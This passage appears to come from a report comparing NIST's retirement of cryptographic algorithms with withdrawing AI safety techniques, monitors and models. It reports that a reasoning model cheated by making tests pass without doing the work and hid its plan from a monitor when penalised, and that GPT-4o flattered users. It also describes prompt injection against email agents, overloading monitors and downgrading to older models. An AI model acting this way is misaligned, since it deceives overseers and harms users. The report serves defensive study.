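Because a language model receives instructions and other text in one stream, an agent that summarises email may follow an instruction in a message to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. One remedy is a fixed ranking of sources, in which the developer's instructions take priority over the user's, and text from websites, documents and emails has no authority.

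In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 to follow such a ranking. The model resisted attacks much better, including some kinds that were absent from its training, and lost little general ability. It also refused some harmless requests.

The ranking is only a learned habit of the model, however, and a clever enough message may still override it. When a cryptographic library adds authentication to every message, it uses ordinary code, and no message can make that code skip the step. Adaptive attacks have defeated most of the published language-model defences that researchers tested, including some that train a model to tell commands from data.

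Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) moved the separation into ordinary code in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Their system, CaMeL, works in four steps:

1. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. A second model reads untrusted text, such as emails, and extracts the information that the program needs. It cannot use any tools.
3. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from.
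4. Before each action, the interpreter checks that record against a security policy. It might, for instance, block an email that would send a private document to an address taken from an untrusted message.

On a standard set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without this protection. The security guarantee covers only the actions in the policy, which somebody has to write. An untrusted document can still cause a false summary that misleads the user, because no forbidden action takes place.

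### Automatic retesting and monitors that block

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, and the customer who supplied the examples may not know this. A provider that offers fine-tuning as a service could run safety tests on every new version before the customer can use it. Suppose the original model wrongly answers 1% of harmful requests and the provider wants to detect a rise to 3%. It could try 1,000 independent requests and hold back any model that answers 20 or more. An unchanged model would fail this test about once in 300 times, and a model whose rate had risen to 3% would pass about 2% of the time.

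The provider would need to include strong attacks as well as direct questions in the requests, and replace them regularly so that customers could not train on them. Repeating the tests would add some cost and delay to every fine-tuning job. People who fine-tune a downloaded model on their own computers could skip the tests.

An API's designer must also decide what happens when a monitor crashes or takes too long. If the product sends the answer anyway, customers may not notice the failure, but no one will catch a harmful answer, and attackers who learn how to overload the monitor can disable it whenever they like. Blocking answers until the monitor recovers prevents this but makes the service less reliable. With 10 million requests a day and a monitor that fails on 0.1% of them, the product would block 10,000 answers daily, nearly all of them harmless.

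A sensible default would be to retry the monitor, then use a simpler backup, and block the answer only if both fail. Providers could make exceptions where giving no response is dangerous. A service for people in a medical emergency, for instance, could show a prepared message with a telephone number instead of an error.

### Errors that no interface can absorb

An encryption library cannot protect data that a programmer never passes to it, and failures of this kind were the largest group of mistakes in the study by Lazar and colleagues. Nor can a library keep a key secret after its owner has published it. After Heartbleed, many websites needed new keys because attackers might have copied the old ones. Durumeric and colleagues found that only 10% of the sites still vulnerable two days after the disclosure replaced their certificates (the documents that tie a key to a website) within the next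 month. Of those that did, 14% reused the old key, so the new certificate gained them nothing.

Cryptographic keys need unpredictable numbers, and a small device that has just started up may have no good source of them. The keys it generates can then be weak, and Lazar and colleagues found no effective technique for preventing such weak keys.

In AI, the hardest errors to guard against are mistakes about what to ask for. In the same project that had the reversed reward, OpenAI trained models to summarise articles. The researchers had told their human judges to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and the judges found copied sentences quick to check. The model learned to copy, and only 2.5% of the sentences in its summaries of news articles were new. The judges preferred these summaries to ones written by people, while the researchers thought the human summaries were better. Testing the code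 would not have revealed the problem, because the code worked as intended.

An agent's interface has the same limit when an authorised user gives a bad instruction. If an employee tells an agent to send a confidential file to the wrong client, the command comes from a trusted source and may satisfy every rule in the policy. The interface can ask for confirmation, but people who see these requests all day tend to approve them without reading them. Making actions reversible where possible would help more, for example by holding outgoing files for ten minutes.

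Customers will also switch off protections that get in the way of legitimate work. A security company may need a model to discuss malware, and a hospital may need frank answers about drug overdoses. A standard could require the provider to record who changed each setting, why, and for which product. It could also require each change to expire unless the customer renews it. An auditor could then see which protections were on when something went wrong.

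## Deprecation: when a method should be withdrawn and by what date

A product setting that expires unless the customer renews it is a small example of planned withdrawal. NIST schedules the withdrawal of whole algorithms, often years ahead. The fifth premise of the case for alignment standards is that developers withdraw failed methods in time. This depends first on whether anyone can use a rule to decide when a method should be withdrawn.

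### What NIST's four statuses permit

NIST keeps its rules in a guideline called SP 800-131A, which it first published in 2011. Barker and Roginsky (2024), in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, a draft of the third revision, define four statuses:

| Status | What users may do |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Use the method as NIST's guidance describes |
| Deprecated | Use it, after the data's owner has weighed a known risk |
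| Disallowed | Nothing, for the stated purpose |
| Legacy use | Only read or check data that they protected earlier |

Legacy use exists because an organization that encrypted its archive with an old cipher still has to open the files. Software should treat those files as if they had no protection. An attacker who can break the cipher can read them anyway, so refusing to decrypt them would achieve nothing, and the owner should replace any passwords they contain. The danger with an old signature is that someone will trust a forgery, so software should treat the signature as invalid or show a warning unless reliable records show that it dates from when the method was still sound.

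A status applies to a particular use of a method. Barker and Roginsky would disallow ECB, the mode that encrypts each block separately, for secret data. They would still accept it in some login checks, where a device encrypts a random number to prove it holds a key. FF1, a mode that keeps the format of data such as card numbers, is acceptable only if the data has at least a million possible values.

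### The schedule for RSA and elliptic curves

A large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody has built one, but NIST has already set dates for ending the use of both. It published a draft plan, IR 8547, in November 2024 and the final version, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), on 27 October 2026. The table shows the schedule for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. A strength of 112 bits means the best known attack on an ordinary computer takes about $2^{112}$ steps.

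| Strength | Draft, 2024 | Final plan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 112 bits | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | The same |
| 128 bits or more | Disallowed after 2035 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |

NIST's draft plan for retiring quantum-vulnerable cryptography would have moved the stronger versions directly from acceptable to disallowed, with no deprecated stage in between. When Moody announced the draft on a mailing list (*NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, 2024), a reader named Mike Gardiner replied that this seemed odd and suggested deprecating everything in 2030 or 2033. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the final plan deprecates every approved key size after 2030. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the five years between deprecation and disallowance in 2035 give lower-risk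 systems and older equipment more time to change.

A June 2026 executive order sets earlier deadlines for the most sensitive federal systems, which must use post-quantum methods for key agreement by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031, according to *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026). The key agreement deadline comes first because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a quantum computer exists.

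The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed this problem as an inequality. Suppose that data must stay secret for $x$ years, that replacing the old method takes $y$ years, and that a suitable quantum computer is $z$ years away. The owner has started too late if

$$x + y > z$$

*NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that NIST found earlier cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years. If a hospital needs 10 years to switch, its records must stay secret for 15 years, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 15 years, an attacker could read the last records sent the old way 10 years too early. A signature that software checks only once, on arrival, needs protection for almost no time, so the change can wait a little longer.

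The inequality can be used to set a deadline only if $z$ is known, and $z$ is a forecast. Coker reports warnings from companies such as Microsoft that $z$ could be as low as five years. A presidential memorandum set the 2035 date as a goal for the whole government.

### What moves a date

New attacks are the most obvious reason to bring a withdrawal date forward. Roginsky and Vassilev (2015) explain in their slides why NIST stopped accepting 80-bit strength. DES, with its 56-bit key, had been broken long before, researchers had found attacks on the hash function SHA-1, and mathematicians were getting better at factoring large numbers. NIST had announced the change in 2005, so users had years of warning.

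Growing computing power also weakens a method, but more predictably. Each time attackers' computing power doubles, it loses one bit of security. Moving from 80 to 112 bits makes an attack $2^{32}$, or about four billion, times harder. If computing power doubled every 18 months, attackers would need 48 years to catch up. A new idea can weaken a method just as much all at once. The symmetry that Claude Mythos Preview found in the signature candidate HAWK removed 26 bits from its smallest version, as much as 39 years of such growth would.

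The third influence is whether a successor is ready, which can make the date earlier or later. NIST had planned to disallow 112-bit public-key methods at the start of 2031. Users would have had to move to 128 bits and later to post-quantum algorithms. After publishing its first post-quantum standards in 2024, NIST decided to spare them the first move. It now intends only to deprecate the 112-bit methods after 2030, because it sees no imminent danger to them. Barker and Roginsky add that users will have to move to 128 bits if practical attacks appear. NIST kept the original date for 112-bit hash functions, since stronger ones are already available and quantum computers threaten them much less.

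A successor may have undiscovered flaws, so NIST lets users combine an old method with a post-quantum one in a hybrid designed to stay secure as long as either part does. Hybrids make systems more complex, and users will usually have to change again to drop the old part.

NIST can measure an algorithm's strength fairly precisely, but it sets the withdrawal date by judgement, after weighing forecasts and the disruption the date would cause. Barker and Roginsky, for example, asked readers whether a 2030 date for the 224-bit hash functions would be an unacceptable burden.

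### The timetable NIST reopened after five weeks

On 3 December 2026, just over five weeks after the final version of IR 8547 came out, NIST (2026) urged organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It also called for reassessing how long the older algorithms will last, because AI tools for analysing them are improving quickly. According to Soghoian, the agency promised to release a more aggressive deprecation timetable soon.

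The statement came a day after the government announced the weaknesses that AI companies had reported privately. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) points out that the agencies had not said how much security margin the affected algorithms had lost or what an attack would cost, so outsiders cannot check whether the evidence justifies an earlier date. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, however, responded to the same American warning by pointing organizations back to its existing timetable, which calls for the most important work to be finished by the start of 2031.

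Hurst suspects the urgency arises because AI is getting better at mathematics and the government knows how slowly it replaces its own systems. He recommends that buyers ask a vendor to demonstrate how to change the algorithm a device uses to check its own software. If the only way is to replace the circuit board, the buyer should find out before signing the contract. NIST calls the ability to make such changes cryptographic agility. This agility makes the exact date less critical, because users who can switch quickly need less warning of a weakness.

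### Three kinds of replacement in AI

The clearest case of one alignment technique replacing another is OpenAI's move from hard refusals to safe-completion in 2025. OpenAI had a successor ready and a controlled comparison to support it. But it had not said beforehand what result would make it give up hard refusals, and it set no date after which they would be unacceptable. After releasing GPT-5, it kept offering o3, which it had trained with hard refusals. Other developers had no obligation to follow. OpenAI had found a better method for its own products, which is a weaker reason to withdraw the old one than a demonstrated break.

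A second case looks more like a safety warning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model at OpenAI on programming tasks. The model sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without doing the work, and it often wrote its plan to cheat in its reasoning, where a monitor could read it. When the researchers penalized such passages during training, the model learned to leave out the plan but kept cheating. They advised developers not to put strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, even if the model performs somewhat worse as a result. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by a group from several companies and research institutes, similarly asks developers to consider how each training decision would affect their ability to monitor a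 model's reasoning.

In NIST's terms, this advice would disallow one use of reinforcement learning, rewarding or penalizing the reasoning itself, and leave the rest acceptable. Its scope is fairly clear, and so is the alternative, which is to monitor the reasoning without training on it. But the advice lacks a threshold. Nobody has established how much training pressure is too much, or how far rewards for the final answer can change the reasoning indirectly. A threshold would have helped in 2026, when graders accidentally saw models' reasoning. The developers reported the mistake, but they had no agreed limit for deciding whether the affected models were still fit for monitoring.

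AI researchers have the most practice at retiring benchmarks. In 2019 Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues released *SuperGLUE*, a set of language tests, about a year after its predecessor, GLUE, because models had already outscored non-expert people on GLUE. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, because it had found faulty tests in many of the tasks that models still failed, and signs that models had seen some of the solutions during training. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and encouraged other developers to switch too. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) treats retirement as the last of five stages in a benchmark's life, so that a benchmark's creators can plan for it from the beginning.

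A benchmark could have a numerical rule for retirement. When two models each solve about 80% of 500 tasks, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to five percentage points between them:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.05$$

This treats the two results as independent, and comparing the models task by task would usually narrow the range. If the leading models stayed within that range of each other for a year, the benchmark could no longer rank them reliably, and its owners could retire it. The rule would work less well for a safety benchmark, because if every model refuses all the harmful requests, developers may have solved the problem, or they may have trained on requests that attackers no longer use.

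### Retiring a model and retiring a technique

AI companies publish withdrawal dates for models. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and both Anthropic and OpenAI list shutdown dates with suggested replacements. These notices resemble NIST's schedules, but a company usually retires a model because a newer one is better or the old one is expensive to run, and the retired model may have no known safety fault.

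Withdrawing a model does not stop a developer from using the same technique in the next one. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users excessively. The company later traced part of the problem to an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward. OpenAI published its explanation, so other developers could learn from it, but did not set a limit on how heavily developers should weight such ratings in training.

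If a standards body disallowed a training technique, every model already trained with it would keep running until someone retired the model.

| Case | Criterion set in advance | Date | Successor ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusals at OpenAI | No | None for the technique | Yes |
| Training on a model's reasoning | No | None | Yes, monitoring without training on it |
| GLUE | No | None | Yes |
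| SWE-bench Verified | No | February 2026, for one company | Yes |
| Commercial models | No safety criterion | Yes | Usually |
| RSA and elliptic curves | In part, as bits of strength | 2030 and 2035, under revision | Yes |

AI developers seem good at producing successors but poor at saying beforehand what would make them switch. That may be reasonable for a benchmark, since an outdated one mostly wastes researchers' time. It is a problem for a safeguard, though, because a company that has to choose its criterion after a failure will be under pressure to choose one its product still meets.

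### Continual updating in place of a fixed standard

NIST recommends a different approach for AI. In June 2026 it published advice based on Apostol Vassilev's theorem about the limits of guardrails, urging developers to abandon the "one and done" model of security, in which they build a set of guardrails and then rely on it. Vassilev, who had co-written the 2015 slides on retiring weak keys, suggests three continuing activities:

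- Red teams look for harmful prompts before real attackers find them.
- Developers update the guardrails whenever someone finds a new attack.
- Operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

Preparing for failure has no close parallel in NIST's algorithm statuses, which concern whether users should rely on a method at all. An operator might restrict what an agent can do, keep backups, or have an earlier version of the model ready to restore.

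For a company that runs its model on its own servers, this approach could replace much of what a deprecation schedule does. The migration time, $y$ in Mosca's terms, is very small for such a company, so it has no need to leave an old monitor running until 2035. A fixed retirement date could even do harm if it encouraged the company to keep a weak monitor until then.

But continual updating doesn't settle when to stop repairing a method and replace it. A developer could block every reported attack on a refusal-training method for years while new ones kept appearing at the same rate. Vassilev's aim of making new attacks too expensive to find suggests a way to decide. Red teams could record how many hours of skilled work each new attack took. Suppose the first took 40 hours, and attacks after three successive updates took 45, 38 and 41. The updates would be blocking individual prompts without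 making the product harder to attack. If the hours instead rose from 40 to 90, 200 and 450, the method would be worth keeping.

Such records would be the closest thing AI safeguards have to a measured security margin. They would be rough because attackers differ in skill, and better AI tools could reduce the hours needed to break a safeguard even if the safeguard had not changed. Red teams would have to repeat the measurement with current tools, much as cryptographers revise their estimates when a better attack appears.

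Vassilev also warns that when hackers find a vulnerability in one company's system, someone soon exploits it in others with the same weakness. Those other companies would learn from a public deprecation notice that they should check their products. Deprecation is therefore still needed alongside continual monitoring, which provides the evidence for deprecating a method and shortens the notice period where one operator controls every copy.

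### A sample deprecation notice

The table contains a notice for an invented method, Contrast Refusal Training. Every name, number and result in it is fictional.

| Field | Sample entry | Can anyone fill it in today? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contrast Refusal Training, version 2, when used to teach chat models to refuse help with cyberattacks | Yes |
| Trigger | Two outside teams, with 200 hours each, obtain forbidden answers to at least 20 of 100 unseen requests on each of three fully updated models | Only by convention |
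| Evidence | Public: the type of attack, success rates and hours spent. Confidential: the working prompts | Yes |
| Replacement | Method B, which allowed at most 2 forbidden answers per 100 on the same models | Only for the models tested |
| Dates | Deprecated on 1 March 2027. Disallowed for training new models from 1 June. Legacy use ends on 1 December | Yes, for hosted models |
| Exceptions | Research, and copies that people have already downloaded | In part |

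The deprecation covers one kind of harm because a method that fails against cyberattack requests may still work against other harmful requests. It also applies to a single version of the method, since developers revise their methods over time. An auditor could check both the kind of harm and the version against a company's training records.

**The trigger** requires three models because a failure on one might have little to do with the method. The teams test fully updated models to give continual updating a fair test. If a model's true failure rate were 10%, a team would get 20 or more forbidden answers from 100 independent requests only about once in 500 tests. These numbers have no deeper justification. A standards body could defend 10 out of 100 just as easily, and for help with biological weapons it would probably want a far lower figure. It would have to publish the threshold before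 the tests, so that neither the developer nor a critic could adjust it to suit the result.

For the **replacement** field, two forbidden answers out of 100 would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%. The evaluators would also have to check that Method B did not get this result by refusing many more harmless requests. Any developer with a different base model would need to test Method B again, whereas NIST can name ML-KEM as a replacement for older key-agreement methods without repeating the cryptanalysis for every customer.

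Hybrids, which run an old and a new method together, could help with deprecation, though only for some techniques. A company can run two monitors side by side for a few months and compare what they catch. It cannot run two refusal-training methods side by side as easily, because both change the same model's weights.

The dates are months apart because developers replace their main models every few months. From June, nobody could train a new model with the method, but existing models could run until December under the legacy rule. NIST's rule for old data suggests that operators of those models should assume the deprecated training provides no protection against cyberattack requests and put an approved monitor in front of the models. If the attack were easy to repeat and could cause serious harm, the standards body could skip the waiting period, just as NIST can withdraw an algorithm immediately.

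The exception for downloaded copies is the weakest part of the notice. The publisher could remove the model from its website, add a warning and release a safer version. A company that had built a product on the old copy could read the notice and switch. But anyone who wanted the old model because its refusals were easy to defeat would keep it.

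## How slowly broken methods leave use

A deprecation notice protects people only once they stop using the old method. The hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 both remained in wide use for more than a decade after researchers first found serious weaknesses in them.

### MD5, from the first warning to Flame

A hash function should make it practically impossible to find a collision, which is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint. Digital signatures depend on this because a signer signs the fingerprint, not the whole file. If two files collide, a signature on one is also valid for the other.

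Ronald Rivest designed MD5 in 1991. Other researchers pointed out weaknesses in 1993 and produced collisions in 2004, according to *MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008). The digital rights group EFF recalls that researchers demonstrated a collision between two certificates less than seven months after the first collision.

In 2008 Sotirov's team turned this weakness into a practical attack. Browsers trust a list of certificate authorities, companies that check who owns a website and sign its certificate. The team prepared two certificates with the same MD5 fingerprint, one for an ordinary website and one that made its holder a certificate authority. A commercial authority signed the first, and the team copied the signature onto the second. They could then have used the forged certificate to impersonate any encrypted website in any common browser. As a precaution,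 they dated it August 2004 so that browsers would treat it as expired.

Six certificate authorities were still using MD5 in 2008, according to a mailing-list summary by Finney (2008), *MD5 considered harmful today*. About 9,000 of the 30,000 certificates that researchers had collected had MD5 signatures, and RapidSSL had issued 97% of those.

Google removed MD5 from Chrome in December 2011, but browser makers as a group took until 2013 to drop it fully, according to Cloudflare's *SHA-1 Deprecation*. In May 2012, researchers discovered Flame, a malicious program that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. It spread by posing as a Windows security update, with a signature its makers had obtained through an MD5 collision. Microsoft had known about the danger and had been replacing MD5 since at least 2008. But it had overlooked a licensing service that still signed with MD5, as Stevens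 explains in *Counter-cryptanalysis*.

### SHA-1 and the length of the delay

NIST standardized SHA-1 in 1995. Ten years later, researchers showed how to find collisions in fewer steps than brute force, though nobody had yet produced one. In 2006 NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical and to switch to SHA-2 by the end of 2010.

Google and the Dutch research institute CWI announced the first public SHA-1 collision in February 2017. Marc Stevens, who had also worked on the forged certificate, said in *CWI, Google announce first collision for Industry Security Standard SHA-1* (2017) that the result proved much of the industry had been too slow to drop SHA-1. In December 2022, NIST announced that it would remove SHA-1 from its last approved uses by the end of 2030.

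| | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| First serious warning | 1993 | 2005 |
| First public collision | 2004 | 2017 |
| Browser makers stop accepting it | 2011 to 2013 | 2017 |
| Time from warning to removal from browsers | 18 to 20 years | 12 years |
| Time from collision to removal from browsers | 7 to 9 years | Almost none |

Browsers accepted SHA-1 for 12 years after the first warning. This is a better measure of the delay than the 25 years between that warning and NIST's final date for SHA-1. Using the longer period would overstate the danger, because since 2010 NIST has approved SHA-1 mainly for purposes such as message authentication codes, where a collision is much less useful to an attacker.

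### Why old methods stay in use

Ryan Sleevi, an engineer on Chrome, proposed a plan for removing SHA-1 in *Intent to Deprecate* (2014). Sleevi explained that certificate authorities had little reason to act first, because an authority that refused to issue SHA-1 certificates would lose customers to one that agreed. The authorities and website owners avoided the trouble of changing, while visitors bore the risk. In the 2008 attack, a forged certificate from one careless authority endangered even visitors to websites that had never dealt with that authority.

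Old devices and long-lived certificates slowed the move to SHA-2. Some older versions of Windows XP could not handle SHA-2 certificates, so a website that switched would have lost visitors using those versions. Certificate authorities could still sell certificates that lasted five years, and some had earlier sold ten-year ones.

Some dependencies on a broken method are discovered only when it is disabled. When Google disabled MD5 in Chrome, businesses and schools found that their web-filtering software, some of it from leading vendors, still relied on it (Chromium Blog's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1*, 2014). About 5% of the internet used MD5 by then, but the share was much higher among corporate security products. Mozilla had the same problem in January 2016, when its first attempt to block new SHA-1 certificates in Firefox affected people behind network appliances that inspect web traffic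 (Mozilla's *Security/CryptoEngineering/SHA-1*).

Many companies were reluctant to replace SHA-1 because an actual collision had seemed impractical, according to *First Collision for Full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017). For 12 years, those companies could point out that nobody had published one.

Some signed documents must remain valid for decades, and their signers can't always find every copy to sign it again. Software that accepts these old signatures may also accept a new forgery with an old date. Bruce Morton of Entrust, a certificate authority, argued against Google's plan to show warnings. He said an attacker needs a collision when an authority signs, so it would be enough for authorities to stop signing with SHA-1 and let the existing certificates expire. Sleevi replied that a browser cannot tell when an authority signed a certificate, because authorities sometimes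 enter an earlier date. The certificate forged in 2008 was dated four years in the past, which supports Sleevi's point.

### How browser makers forced the change

Sleevi concluded from the MD5 experience that authorities would keep issuing SHA-1 certificates for as long as browsers accepted them. Website owners also tended to ignore emails about such changes. Google therefore made the problem visible to the sites' visitors. From late 2014, successive versions of Chrome showed progressively worse symbols beside the address of any site whose SHA-1 certificate would still be valid in 2017: first a padlock with a yellow triangle, then the blank page used for unencrypted sites, and finally a padlock with a red cross. Microsoft had already announced that Windows would reject SHA-1 certificates from January 2017.

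In Firefox, the share of encrypted traffic that used SHA-1 fell from over 50% in 2015 to 3.5% in May 2016 and 0.8% that October, according to Softpedia's *Firefox 51 to show "Untrusted Connection" error* (2016). By the time Mozilla disabled SHA-1 for all Firefox users in February 2017, the change affected well under 0.1% of web traffic.

Microsoft's rules also contributed, by stopping certificate authorities from issuing new SHA-1 certificates after 2015. Both the warnings and the rules came from companies that could make a website stop working for its visitors, and together they achieved more in about two years than published advice had in nine.

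The traffic figures give little weight to the many small websites. In November 2016 the security company Venafi estimated that 35% of websites still used SHA-1 (Dark Reading's *As Deadline Looms, 35 Percent of Web Sites Still Rely on SHA-1*, 2016). This estimate and the traffic figures can both be right, because most popular sites had already switched. Google (2016) also let businesses keep using SHA-1 certificates on their internal networks until 2019. A standards body that counted only traffic would have concluded that the switch was complete while millions of websites still used SHA-1.

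### Post-quantum cryptography in late 2026

The first part of the move to post-quantum cryptography has gone much faster. NIST published the final standard in 2024. By late October 2025, most human traffic to Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, used post-quantum encryption, according to the company's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). The share of browser traffic passed two-thirds by June 2026 (Cloudflare's *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone*, 2026), and 73% of human connections had this protection by December (GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade*, 2026).

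Most website owners did nothing to bring this about. Browser makers added the new method to their updates, and Cloudflare switched it on for every site it serves. Engineers working on TLS had also settled on one hybrid of old and new key agreement. Makers of equipment for IPsec, another internet encryption protocol, instead sold their own incompatible post-quantum methods, and this delayed the change by years.

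The 73% covers only the connection between a visitor and Cloudflare. Cloudflare often has to fetch the page from the website's own server, and that second connection may still use older encryption. Cloudflare's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* tracks those servers separately.

Signatures are much further behind. The connections in the 73% still use older signatures to prove the website's identity. Replacing them requires matching changes by browsers, servers, certificate authorities and the public logs that record certificates. The new signatures are also larger, which can slow short connections. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue a new kind of certificate by the end of March 2027. In December, Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for completing the whole change from 2029 to 2027 because AI had sped up research on attacks.

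Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested a million public web addresses between July 2025 and March 2026. They too found that one hybrid method dominated key agreement while authentication lagged, and that adoption varied between sectors.

Other organizations are less prepared than Cloudflare. In a survey by Sectigo, which sells certificates, 38% of respondents said they had fully assessed their exposure to quantum attacks, but only 4% had fully automated certificate management (Ivezic, *State of Crypto Agility 2026*, 2026). In June, US government guidance still listed routers, firewalls, email servers and databases among the products for which post-quantum methods were not yet widely available. Shostack expects the hardest work to be in systems that nobody maintains (*Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, 2026). The NSA has warned that equipment bought now without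 post-quantum protection could need costly replacement later, as Matishak and Martin reported.

Replacing a method late can occasionally save money. According to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the NSA urged organizations in 2005 to replace RSA with elliptic curves, then in 2015 advised those that had not yet switched to save their money for post-quantum methods. Organizations that had ignored the first request avoided a migration, but they were lucky that RSA, unlike MD5, held up in the meantime.

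### Cryptographic agility and its risks

Changing an algorithm can take years, but engineers can prepare for the next change by building in cryptographic agility, which lets them alter a setting instead of redesigning the system. TLS does this by giving each combination of algorithms a number. The browser sends a list of the numbers it supports, and the server chooses one. To introduce a new algorithm, engineers add its code and number at both ends and leave most of the protocol unchanged.

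This flexibility can let an attacker choose the weakest option. In 2014 researchers published POODLE, an attack on SSLv3, an outdated predecessor of TLS. Many servers still supported SSLv3 for old browsers, so an attacker on the network could force newer browsers to fall back to it, which is called a downgrade attack. People who had updated their software remained at risk until someone removed the old option.

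Cloudflare worries that governments will repeat the mistake. The US executive order of June 2026 told agencies to "transition" to post-quantum methods without saying whether they must also switch off the old ones. An agency could install the new method, report that it had finished and remain open to a downgrade attack. A standard for AI safeguards would likewise need to specify what withdrawing one involves.

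Each extra algorithm also adds code that engineers must write, test and keep secure. Cloudflare therefore recommends building systems that can switch algorithms without supporting every algorithm at once.

Agility also helps only if an organization knows which algorithms it uses. Cloudflare's *Using AI to chart a course for our post-quantum migration* (2026) describes an internal tool that uses AI to search the company's code for cryptography. But a complete inventory may be out of date by the time it is finished, and it won't list systems that should encrypt their data but don't. Cloudflare advises organizations to start with the systems where a failure would do the most harm.

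### Hosted models and released weights

An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can replace a monitor for all its customers at once, much as Cloudflare switched on post-quantum encryption. It can sometimes replace the model just as quickly. OpenAI could do this after a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, because the previous version was still available.

Retiring a model entirely takes longer because people come to depend on it. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and retired it in January 2026, after 22 months. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Still, 22 months is much shorter than the 12 years that browsers kept accepting SHA-1 after the first warning.

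Keeping old models available also allows a kind of downgrade. If a company improves the refusals of its newest model but still offers an older one, an attacker can select the older one. An attacker could also reach the older model if the service switched to it automatically when busy. A company that withdraws a refusal-training method would therefore have to remove every model that depends on it or put a strong enough monitor in front of each.

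None of this works for models with published weights. Tulu 3 8B, the model in Malik and colleagues' reward-model experiment, is derived from Meta's Llama 3.1. If Meta withdrew Llama 3.1, Tulu 3 and every other model derived from it would keep working. Searching for copies by hash would also miss these models, because changing even one number in the weights changes the file's hash.

The cost of replacement would also fall on the wrong people, as it did with certificates. A business that had built a product on a withdrawn model would have to pay to fine-tune and test a new one, while the victims of any misuse might be strangers. Cloud companies and model-sharing websites could act somewhat like browser makers by refusing to host withdrawn versions, but people could still use copies on their own computers.

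### Replacing a monitor or a trained behaviour

The work of replacing a technique depends mostly on whether it changed the model's weights.

| Technique | What the developer must replace | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that reads text | A separate classifier | Choose a new threshold and test it with the main model |
| Probe | A small classifier | Train it on the main model's activations |
| Refusal training | The main model's weights | Retest the whole model, retrain any probes and ask customers to redo their fine-tuning |
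| Reward model | Nothing in the running product | Retrain every model whose behaviour it shaped |

A developer whose refusal-training method is weak can train the current model further, which is the quickest option but may leave some of the old weakness in place or disturb other safeguards. The developer could instead return to a saved copy from before post-training and repeat all the later stages with a better method. If the weakness comes from the pre-training data, the developer may have to start again from pre-training.

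The computing cost of the second option can be low. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, of which post-training took 5,000, or roughly 0.2%. At the rental price DeepSeek assumed, post-training cost about $10,000 out of $5.6 million. These figures leave out salaries, data and earlier experiments, and developers have since put much more computing power into post-training. For many companies, the larger cost would probably be testing the new model and moving customers to it.

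While the developer prepares a replacement, a monitor can reduce the risk from the old model. Cryptography has a similar stopgap. In *Counter-cryptanalysis*, Stevens describes a program that checks a file for traces of a known type of collision attack, so that people can keep using old signatures more safely. The check takes about 15 times as long as computing an ordinary SHA-1 hash, or 224 times as long for MD5. It should almost never flag an innocent file. When Stevens ran it on Flame's certificate, it revealed a previously unknown variant of the attack. AI monitors are far less exact, and like Stevens's program, they may miss types of attack their designers didn't know about.

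### Contests that outlast the models

Short model lifetimes make it easier to withdraw a training technique. If a standards body disallowed one for new models, most hosted models that used it might be gone within about two years without any recall. But short lifetimes also make it harder to choose a good technique.

NIST published the AES standard four years and two months after calling for a new cipher. A contest on the same schedule that opened in November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, would produce its standard in January 2027. Its organizers would have written the rules about two years before the first widely used reasoning models, so the rules would probably not have mentioned monitors that read a model's reasoning. If the organizers had asked for the best way to train a model to comply or refuse, the standard would come out more than a year after OpenAI moved on to safe-completion.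 On the post-quantum contest's timetable, the standard would not appear until 2030.

Organizers could shorten the contest to a year, but they would lose much of the evidence that makes a cryptographic competition valuable. Rainbow and SIKE would both have survived a one-year contest.

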